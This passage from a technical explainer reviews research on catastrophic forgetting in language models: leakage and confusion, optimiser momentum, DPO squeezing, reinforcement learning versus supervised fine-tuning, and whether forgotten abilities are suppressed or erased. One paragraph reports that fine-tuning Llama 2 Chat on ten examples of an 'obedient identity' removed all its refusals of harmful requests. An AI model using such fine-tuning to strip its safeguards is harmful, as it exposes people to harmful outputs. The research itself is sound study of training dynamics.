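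The first term on the right measures confusion between the correct old answer and the incorrect ones. The second measures leakage, the loss of probability from the set of old answers to other tokens. The split is exact because the probability of the correct answer is the probability of the old set times the probability of the correct answer within that set.

A single softmax step can raise the old-task loss mostly through leakage. Suppose the second and third tokens in the earlier table are the old answers, and the second is right. The step raises the old-task loss by 0.49 nats, of which 0.45 is leakage and 0.04 is confusion. The total probability of the two old answers falls from 0.50 to 0.32, but the right one remains more likely than the wrong one.

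Ruscio and colleagues measured leakage and confusion in three small models, Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B. Each model trained for 600 updates on judging film reviews and then for 128 on sorting news articles by topic. They repeated this with three random seeds and two choices of answer words for the news task, for a total of 18 runs. Leakage rose in all 18, while confusion fell in 16. In most runs the model became better at choosing between the old answers but less likely to give either. This is how the models in the three Pythia runs described earlier could score zero on film reviews while still usually ranking the right old answer above the wrong one.

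In all nine pairs of runs, leakage was greater when the news task used different answer words from the old task than when it reused the old ones. Softmax would produce this difference, since training on a reused word raises the logit of an old answer. However, the instructions changed along with the words, so they may also have contributed. In a separate set of three pairs, one showed greater leakage with the reused words.

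These results come from tasks with one-token answers. Leakage is harder to define for translation or programming, where nobody can list all the acceptable answers. A model could also fail at these tasks by giving the right kind of answer with the wrong content.

### Old gradients in the optimiser's memory

Adam's running average of gradients keeps pushing the weights in directions that suited an earlier version of the model. In Ruscio and colleagues' experiments, each update multiplied the old average by 0.9 and added 0.1 times the current gradient. Once the average has built up, gradients at least five updates old carry 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the weight, compared with 10% for the current gradient.

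They replayed 13 of the runs, split each update into the part due to the current gradient and the part due to earlier ones, and used the first term of the step formula to estimate each part's effect on leakage. By these estimates, summed over each run, earlier gradients increased leakage and current gradients reduced it in all 13 runs. In one Qwen run, the earlier gradients contributed an estimated 11.2 nats and the current ones −2.7, for a total of 8.5, compared with an actual rise of 10.5.

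Among the earlier gradients, the harm came from the older ones. The table breaks down their contributions in one Pythia-410M run.

| Source of the push | Estimated effect on leakage (nats) |
|---|---|
| New-task gradients 1–4 updates old | −0.65 |
| New-task gradients 5–16 updates old | +3.38 |
| New-task gradients 17 or more updates old | +1.84 |
| Gradients left over from the old task | +0.02 |

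Gradients five or more updates old increased leakage in all 13 replays, and gradients one to four updates old reduced it in 12. One possible explanation is overshoot. If the logit of "Sports" has already risen too far, the current gradient pushes it back down, but gradients from when it was too low keep pushing it up. The measurements show which gradients increased leakage, but not that their age was the reason.

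To test whether the stored gradients affect forgetting, Ruscio and colleagues erased the running average at updates 8, 32 and 64 and continued training for another 32 updates. They rescaled the first step after each reset to its original length, so that the reset at first changed only the step's direction. On average, the resets lowered the final old-task loss in all six Adam runs, three with Pythia and three with SmolLM2.

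In Pythia, the resets reduced leakage by 0.23 nats but increased confusion by 0.10. Old-task accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points when the model could give any answer, but by only 0.1 when it was limited to the old answers. The resets mainly made the model more likely to give an old answer, without making it better at choosing the right one.

Much of this benefit may have come from learning the new task more slowly. When Ruscio and colleagues compared Pythia runs at equal new-task loss, the resets lowered the old-task loss by 0.026 nats at one level and raised it by 0.004 at another. At the eighth update, a reset immediately helped one SmolLM2 run and hurt another.

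Forgetting doesn't require stored gradients. With Adam's momentum (its running average of gradients) switched off, Pythia's old-task loss still rose by 0.9 to 1.5 nats in three runs. Under plain gradient descent, it rose by 0.7 and 2.6 nats in two runs and fell by 0.3 in the third. The learning rate and how well the model had learned the old task differed between optimisers, so these runs don't show which optimiser causes the least forgetting.

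### Training that pushes answers down

Some training methods also directly lower the probability of unwanted answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning can also make low-scoring answers less likely.

Pushing a token down reverses the softmax step. The token's logit falls by η(1 − p), where η is the learning rate and p is the token's probability. Every other token's logit rises by η times its own probability, so the most likely of them rises most. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, pushing down the third at a learning rate of 1 changes them to 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07. Almost all of the 0.13 that the third token loses goes to the first.

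The result is stranger when the rejected token is already very unlikely. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.800, 0.199 and 0.001, and the third token is rejected. Pushing its probability down changes the three to about 0.880, 0.120 and 0.0002. The rejected token loses less than 0.001, but the second token, which wasn't in the training example, loses two-fifths of its probability to the first.

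Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that when only the output layer is trained, one such step always lowers the rejected token's probability and raises that of the most likely other token. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the distribution. They tend to lose more when the model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens, as pretrained language models usually do, and when the rejected token was less likely before the step.

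They found the same pattern when they trained language models with DPO. The probability of nearly every answer they tracked eventually fell, including that of the preferred answers. To find where the probability had gone, they tracked the most likely token at each position, given the preferred answer up to that point. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO concentrates the probabilities further, and it made other answers lose probability faster.

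If unlikely rejected answers cause the squeezing, making them more likely beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland did this by including the rejected answers in the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Other answers then lost probability more slowly during DPO. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges had slightly favoured the ordinary model.

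The source of the rejected answers matters for the same reason. The model in training often assigns low probability to answers from a person or another model, and tends to assign higher probability to answers it has just produced. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that trains on the model's own answers.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that lowering an answer's probability becomes harmful when training continues to do so after the answer is already very unlikely, because there is little left to gain and other answers can still lose probability. It proposes weakening the gradient in those cases. It also warns that the gap between preferred and rejected answers can keep widening while both become less likely, so a developer who monitors only that gap could miss the damage.

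Lowering the probability of rejected answers explains only part of what DPO does to a model. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO loss and found that raising the probability of preferred answers mainly determined how the model ended up behaving on data like its training set. Lowering the probability of rejected answers limited this change early on and had more influence later, on data unlike the training set.

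The link between squeezing and catastrophic forgetting is still partly an inference. Ren and Sutherland tracked different answers to the kind of question the models were trained on, but did not test old tasks such as translation or arithmetic. Squeezing could affect those tasks through shared output vectors, but how much forgetting it causes there remains to be measured.

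## Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Reinforcement learning also changes a model by gradient steps through a softmax, so it can cause forgetting. In most direct comparisons, though, it reduces performance on old tasks far less than supervised fine-tuning does. Researchers agree more about this pattern than about its cause.

### What a reward does to each answer

Supervised fine-tuning pushes up only the given answer, whereas in reinforcement learning the push depends on how well each answer scores. Suppose a prompt has a few possible one-token answers, and answer i has probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ. The model's average reward on the prompt is r̄ = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. The slope of that average with respect to the answer's logit is pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). A policy-gradient update, the basic step of reinforcement learning in language models, therefore changes the logit on average by

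change in logit = learning rate × pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the third earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. The table compares one reinforcement learning step with the softmax step shown earlier, which imitates the first answer. Both use a learning rate of 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Logit change, reward | Probability after | Logit change, imitation | Probability after |
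|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.53 | +0.5 | 0.68 |
| Second (correct) | 0.30 | +0.06 | 0.31 | −0.3 | 0.18 |
| Third (wrong) | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.16 | −0.2 | 0.14 |

Imitation lowers the second correct answer's logit more than the wrong answer's. Reinforcement learning raises the logits of both correct answers, but it raises the likelier one's slightly more because each change is proportional to the answer's probability. If this continues in small steps until the wrong answer has a probability of 1%, the first answer reaches about 78% and the second drops to about 21%, although both earn full reward.

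Reinforcement learning also changes the model less for the same progress. A second reinforcement learning step brings the chance of a correct answer to 86%, about the same as after the single imitation step. At that point, the KL divergence, with the starting probabilities as the first argument, is 0.016 nats for reinforcement learning and 0.071 nats for imitation.

The formula describes the average update, but real training uses a handful of sampled answers. In the common version of the method, each sampled answer's weight is its reward minus the average reward of its group. These weights add up to zero, so their effects on the logit of an unsampled answer cancel out. That answer's probability can change only because other logits change or because updates for other prompts change shared model parameters. If all the sampled answers earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the prompt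 has no effect on the model. Imitation, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of its chosen answer until it reaches 100%.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning forgets less because the trained model ends closer to the starting model on the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. Six public tests of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and Python served as the old tasks. In a fourth experiment, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights learned to pick up a can, and the old task was opening and closing drawers. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

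Learning more usually means forgetting more, so researchers trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate, and compared the best trade-offs. With reinforcement learning, scores on the new task rose while scores on the old ones hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores only by losing old abilities. The contrast was greatest in maths, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a steep loss. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion weights as in those with 3 billion.

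To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of complete training runs. These would have taken too much compute with language models, so they used a small image network. It first learned from 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, and then trained on digits alone. The old task was to recognise clothing. The new task was to name any digit of the same parity as the one shown, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. In one supervised version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. With reinforcement learning, the network could give any correct digit.

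The drop in clothing accuracy followed the same curve for every training method when plotted against the KL divergence from the starting network on the digits. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.71 in the language models. The table shows how well other measures predicted forgetting in the small network.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, starting model first | 0.96 |
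| KL divergence on the new task, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, scaled by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Largest stretch in any direction (spectral norm) of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The fourth measure closely resembles the curvature formula that Watts and colleagues used, so its poor performance suggests that many of these runs went beyond the range where that formula is accurate.

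Shenfeld and colleagues also rejected the popular explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because its updates are sparse. Mukherjee and colleagues had reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding. Many developers train in bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that a tiny change to a weight can round to no change. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

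If forgetting depends on distance on the new task, supervised fine-tuning on the right data should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues took the starting network's probabilities for each image, discarded the wrong labels, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and drew a training label from the result. In the three-answer example, these targets would be 62.5% for the first answer and 37.5% for the second. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels gave a better trade-off than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. At least in this small network, the benefit came from which answers the network learned to give, and supervised training could produce it too.

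It is less clear why KL divergence on the digits should predict forgetting on clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain it. One clue they offer is that updates causing a larger KL divergence on the digits also tended to point more in the direction that raised the loss on clothing.

### What the theorem assumes

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem about why reinforcement learning should stay close to the starting model. They treat each round of training as two steps. The first discards wrong answers and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which gives the always-correct distribution closest to the current model. The second finds the distribution closest to that one among those the model can represent. Repeating these steps leads to the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, here with the new model as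 the first argument.

The proof requires a finite set of answers and a reward of either 0 or 1. The model must belong to an exponential family of distributions and be able to reach perfect accuracy. The second step must be exact each time, or its errors must have a finite sum.

The proof assumes that models form an exponential family, which neural networks in general do not, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Two of its other assumptions conflict if taken literally. One is that every answer has some probability ("full support"), and the other is that a model can always be correct, which would require wrong answers to have zero probability. The result can therefore only describe a limit that training approaches.

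Small gradient steps need not approach that limit either. In the three-answer example, the theorem's procedure keeps the ratio between the two correct answers at 5 to 3, but the gradient steps widened it to nearly 4 to 1 by the time the wrong answer had fallen to 1%. They still kept far more of the second answer than imitating only the first would have. The theorem is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect, but the effect is less precise than the theorem implies.

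### Fresh answers or negative examples?

Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways: the model trains on its own current answers, and it receives explicit pushes away from bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry task with four training methods:

- GRPO trains on the model's own answers, good and bad.
- "1–0 Reinforce" also samples from the current model but trains only on the correct answers.
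- Supervised fine-tuning uses correct answers from an outside source.
- SimPO, a preference method related to DPO, uses correct and incorrect answers from outside sources.

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like supervised fine-tuning, so the source of the answers mattered more than whether training included bad examples.

The policy-gradient formula explains why the first two should be so similar. Training only on correct samples gives each correct sample a weight of 1 and each wrong sample a weight of 0. The logits of wrong answers still fall, because softmax lowers them whenever a correct answer is sampled. In the three-answer example, the wrong answer's logit falls by 0.16 on average. Subtracting the average reward makes the updates less noisy but leaves their average unchanged.

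Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rival view, that negative examples explain the benefit, to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The June 2026 version of that paper instead explains the benefit by selective updates. When all the sampled answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the prompt does not change the weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model towards the given answer even if it already answers reliably or the question is far too hard for it.

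Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on seven question-answering tasks, one after another. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, supervised fine-tuning cut the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it to 48.3%. Removing the KL penalty barely changed average accuracy on the seven tasks, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times.

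These figures probably overstate the advantage of reinforcement learning itself. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, and lower rates reduce forgetting on their own. GRPO also learned less on one of the tasks, answering questions about medical images. It raised the score from 21.8% to 41.3%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 62.2%. Not every form of reinforcement learning protected the model. ReMax, which compares one sampled answer with the model's default answer, cut the MMLU-Pro score by 12.1 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

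The evidence for selective updates is also weak. Lai and colleagues show that training goes badly on questions the model never gets right, but they measured accuracy on the training questions, not on old tasks. When they removed these questions before training, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Removing them should have made little difference if they contributed almost nothing.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these explanations in text-only models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model trained on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The old tasks were the two it did not train on, plus competition maths and two safety tests. The supervised answers came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The table gives the change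 on the new task and the average loss on the old ones, in percentage points. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method that does not subtract an average reward.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain / loss | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
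| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO learned more than twice as much as supervised fine-tuning and forgot nothing, so its advantage there can't come from learning less. REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO but also forgot little, which counts against the idea that GRPO's way of weighting answers protects the model. Removing the KL penalty also made little difference, except when the Llama models trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning forgets less mainly because it trains on fresh, on-policy answers.

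One of their results seems at first to conflict with RL's Razor. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model and used the correct ones for supervised fine-tuning. These answers are samples from the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model, the same kind of data that beat reinforcement learning in the small image network. Here, training on them caused severe forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on old tasks after training on MMLU this way, compared with 0.3 under GRPO.

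The two findings are compatible if forgetting depends on how far the model ends up from its starting point rather than on where the data came from. Sampled labels can represent the whole distribution of a one-token answer because it has few alternatives, but a long written answer has a vast number of correct versions, and five samples cover almost none of them. Imitating those five raises their probability at the expense of the rest, just as imitating the first answer did in the three-answer example. The fine-tuned model did end up far from its starting point on MMLU, with a KL divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO.

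Fresh samples avoid this because the model keeps training on different versions. Chen and colleagues found that the samples don't have to be fresh at every step. When they sampled new correct answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat its usual accuracy on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Training on answers collected during a GRPO run worked nearly as well as GRPO. Lambert classifies *Retaining by Doing* and *RL's Razor* under "implicit regularization", meaning that the training procedure restrains the model without an explicit penalty.

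### Where KL divergence falls short

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues had. The correlation was 0.52 across two small models, three tasks and three training methods. Combining the tasks may have lowered the correlation, because divergences on Countdown were often more than ten times those on the other tasks, but forgetting was not correspondingly greater.

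But the pattern also fails within tasks. Chen and colleagues' figures allow six comparisons between supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers and on the larger model's answers. In four of them, the version with the larger divergence forgot less. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on MMLU, for example, using its own answers led to a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while using the larger model's answers led to a divergence of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points. KL divergence separated reinforcement learning from both supervised methods in every case, but it did not reliably predict which supervised method would forget more.

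*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), a study of a model's internals, raises a similar doubt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same collection of science questions that Shenfeld and colleagues drew on. They report that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, even though the model trained with reinforcement learning had a larger KL divergence from the starting model.

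They looked for an explanation in the attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. In each model, they searched for a circuit, a set of heads that together determine the answer. They replaced heads' activity with activity from an altered question and looked for a small set whose replacement changed the answer accordingly. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the total. The circuit after reinforcement learning shared about 68% of those heads, and the one after supervised fine-tuning shared about 52%.

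Chance alone would produce much of this overlap. The supervised model's circuit contained 46% of all heads, so a random set of the same size would share about 46% of the starting circuit. For reinforcement learning, the figure is 51%. The overlap is clearly above chance for reinforcement learning but only slightly above it for supervised fine-tuning. The supervised result could mean that fine-tuning reorganised the circuit thoroughly, or that the search finds somewhat different heads each time.

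The study is also an indirect test of RL's Razor. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' finding concerns the new one, and they give no figures for it. They started reinforcement learning from the model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. They also identified the circuits using chemistry questions, so the surviving heads matter for the new task but may not support old abilities. The result still fits the general point that outputs can change a great deal while much of the computation behind them stays in place.

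### When reinforcement learning forgets

Training on a model's own answers should protect it from forgetting only if those answers already include some that are nearly right. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation that represents behaviours as bell curves, with a large curve for old abilities and a smaller one for the model's first attempt at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning takes samples from the target, and fitting those samples moved probability out of the large curve. Reinforcement learning takes samples from the model, and it mostly moved the smaller curve towards the target. When the target was farther away, however, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. When the model had only a single curve, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, losing 0.70 of the overlap with the old behaviour instead of 0.64.

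Real models also show large losses. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Luo team that tested BLOOMZ in 2023) suspected that earlier studies had used tasks too familiar to the models. Lai and colleagues, for example, used some datasets that were years older than their model, which could have seen them or similar material in pretraining. Luo and Wang's team instead trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent image-and-text tasks in sequence, including navigation, visual puzzles and medical questions. The table shows average accuracy on the five tasks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

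| Training | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |

GRPO lost about half as much as supervised fine-tuning, but 11 points is still a large loss. Its accuracy on navigation started at 20.8% and ended at 15.3%. On eleven general tests outside the sequence, the average score also fell, from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning.

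Luo and colleagues argue that KL divergence on the new task is the wrong quantity to watch, because forgetting happens on old ones. They prove a limit on the loss of average reward on an old task:

loss of reward ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average per-token divergence KL(old ‖ new) on the old task, measured on answers sampled from the old model. By this formula, a model that hardly changes on an old task can't lose much reward there, but the guarantee is weak for long answers. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a divergence of only 0.002 nats per token allows the reward to fall from 1 to 0.

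Their criticism of Shenfeld and colleagues is partly misplaced. They describe *RL's Razor* as crediting the KL penalty in the training objective, but its experiments had no such penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues also accept that change on old tasks would be the natural thing to measure, but they measure change on the new task because nobody can list everything a pretrained model can do. How well the new task stands in for the old ones probably depends on how similar they are, as Luo and colleagues point out.

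Average scores can hide much of the damage. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on single tasks from the same collection, then tested them on ten general benchmarks. After GRPO on medical questions, the 2-billion-weight model's score on its worst-affected benchmark fell by 67% of its starting value. The losses were mostly in abilities such as counting objects and reading documents. Scores on science and reasoning tests rose in the same runs, so the overall average hardly changed. The damaged model still wrote fluent, well-organised reasoning, but it described objects that weren't in the picture, answered too early and stopped checking its answers.

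Kumar and colleagues also ran a small experiment with the same two kinds of picture as the one in *RL's Razor*, clothing and digits. They pretrained a network on clothing alone and then used GRPO to teach it digit parity. Its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. The network in *RL's Razor*, which had seen both kinds of picture in pretraining, forgot slowly under reinforcement learning. Other details may differ, but the simulation with bell curves would predict this contrast. A network with no experience of the new task has to move a long way to learn it, and sampling from its own answers can't keep it close to where it began.

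Familiarity with the task may also help explain why text-only models seem to forget less. Kumar and colleagues tested four of them and found far less forgetting than in models that process images. The text tasks in these studies are mostly maths, science and instruction following, which modern models have already been trained on extensively. InstructGPT is an exception, with a large loss in French translation, but its reward was based on human rankings rather than a program that checks answers.

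### Narrowing within the trained task

Reinforcement learning can also make a model lose solutions to the very kind of problem it is training on. Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't reveal this, so researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability m on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 86% to about 50%, because the model usually solved the second problem within 64 attempts before training and almost never does afterward.

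*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their starting models when k was small, but the starting models did better when k was large. The paper also found that the starting models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers, and concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities came from the starting models and were limited by them. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

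The policy-gradient formula suggests how such narrowing could arise. Correct answers that are already likely gain the most, as in the three-answer example. Rare correct answers often go unsampled. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, about 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, so the prompt usually provides no useful signal while updates for other prompts keep changing the weights.

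*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* tested whether the order in which a model produces its training data contributes to forgetting. Even when the set of prompts is fixed, the answers the model samples and the prompts that provide a signal change as the model changes. The researchers saved every answer that scored above its group's average in a GRPO run, then used supervised fine-tuning to train two copies of the same starting model on those answers, one in the original order and the other in shuffled order.

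Training on the answers in their original order led to more forgetting of the trained task than training on them in shuffled order in all six combinations of model and subject, and to lower pass@64 in five. With Llama-3.2-3B on coding, the success rate on each problem ended an average of 12.4 points below its peak with the original order and 4.3 points below with the shuffled order. Pass@64 was 71.2% with the original order and 77.6% with the shuffled order. Both copies of the model saw the same answers, so the difference must come from the order. Training on fresh answers may protect old tasks, but later answers can displace earlier ones within the trained task.

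The same paper's results partly contradict the claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its starting point. In maths and coding, pass@1 rose while pass@k at large k fell below the starting model's, as the 2025 study had found. On logic puzzles and cryptarithms, in which letters stand for digits in a sum, both measures rose. The starting model solved only 6.5% of the logic puzzles on a single attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solved 93.4% on one attempt and 98.0% within 64. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues, contrary to the 2025 study, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting point when training follows a curriculum, a planned progression of problems.

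Narrowing can also stop learning. On the cryptarithms, ordinary reinforcement learning stalled within about 150 steps, with pass@1 and pass@64 both at 31.8%. The model solved each puzzle on either nearly every attempt or none, so its sampled answers to each puzzle all earned the same reward and the updates vanished. When the researchers also trained the model on correct answers saved from earlier in the run, it recovered puzzles it had stopped solving and reached a pass@1 of 58.6%.

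## Is the lost ability erased or only suppressed?

When a fine-tuned model no longer writes French, the ability may be erased, meaning the weights no longer represent it, or suppressed, meaning the weights still represent it but the model doesn't use it. A benchmark can give the same low score in both cases, so researchers need other tests.

If an ability is only suppressed, it should be easy to restore, perhaps with a different prompt or a few training examples. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect one kind of information in a network's hidden states, might also find it inside the model. If the ability is erased, relearning it should take as much training as learning it did. The fair comparison is with a similar model that never had the ability, because a model trained on English will learn French faster than an untrained one.

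### Changing the prompt

In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from a prompt. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes forgetting under this "task inference" hypothesis as a bias towards new abilities rather than a loss of old ones.

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model treats a film review as a request for a "positive" or "negative" label 90% of the time and picks the right label in 95% of those cases, for an accuracy of about 86%. If fine-tuning cuts the 90% to 5% and leaves the 95% unchanged, accuracy falls to about 5%, although the model can judge reviews as well as before. Leakage that preserves the ranking of the old answers has the same effect. A prompt that looks unlike the fine-tuning data should reverse the loss. Kotha's team found that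 such prompts, including translations into another language, could bring old behaviour back.

Sun and colleagues objected that the evidence came from synthetic data and small transformers, so they looked for similar evidence in models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on a series of tasks, with written reasoning before each answer, and then tested it on the earlier tasks. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, one model output "Health and Wellness", a label from a different task.

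They first gave the models the beginning of a correct line of reasoning. Llama 2 13B needed the first 40% of the reasoning to regain its earlier accuracy on two tests of this kind, Llama 2 7B needed 50%, Mistral 7B 60% and Qwen2 0.5B 80%. But anything beyond the first 20% starts to give away useful information, so the models may have been following the hints. With only the first 20%, the 7B and 13B models recovered part of their accuracy.

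In a second test, the researchers took 100 forgotten questions per task and used an automatic search to find a meaningless string of tokens to add to each one. With these strings, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Mistral 7B answered all of its forgotten questions correctly on one of the tasks.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The search tailored a string to each question to elicit either the right answer or the start of correct reasoning. When a question has only two or three possible labels, such a search could probably also steer the model to a wrong one. A string found on one set of questions would be more convincing evidence if it also worked on a new set.

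### Retraining on a few examples

A chat model that stops refusing harmful requests after training on ten examples can start refusing them again after training on ten more. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity. Its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model, and the score rose to about 99%.

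However, refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by testing facts that the retraining examples did not contain. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

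To see whether the facts had survived, they took copies of the model from different points in this training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero, because the first half didn't contain the answers to the second. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end of the run, 62,500 steps in. These scores count only exact answers, while the 10% counts any answer whose first token is correct, so the true recovery was if anything larger.

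Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". In their account, the model kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The first steps of training on the new people seemed to undo what the model had learned about answering the old questions.

### Old facts that return by themselves

Forgotten facts can sometimes return while a model trains only on new ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B. They split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, into two halves, and used one half for people in A and the other for people in B. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

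Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, even though A never reappeared in training. It then declined slowly. When the new people had answers from both halves, recall of both A and B declined slowly, with no collapse or recovery.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse by what the prompts have in common. "The hometown of … is" looks much the same whatever the name, so the hidden states for all such prompts share a component. At first, the errors on the new facts all call for the same correction, which is to favour answers from B's half. The hidden state for an old fact therefore changes by about

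change in old hidden state ≈ −learning rate × α × average error on the new facts

where α measures how much the prompts have in common. What is specific to one new fact has a weight of only 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the simplified model that the researchers used for this analysis, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the shared correction had a weight of 0.5 and each individual one 0.008. The model therefore learns the shared part first, and all the old facts move together.

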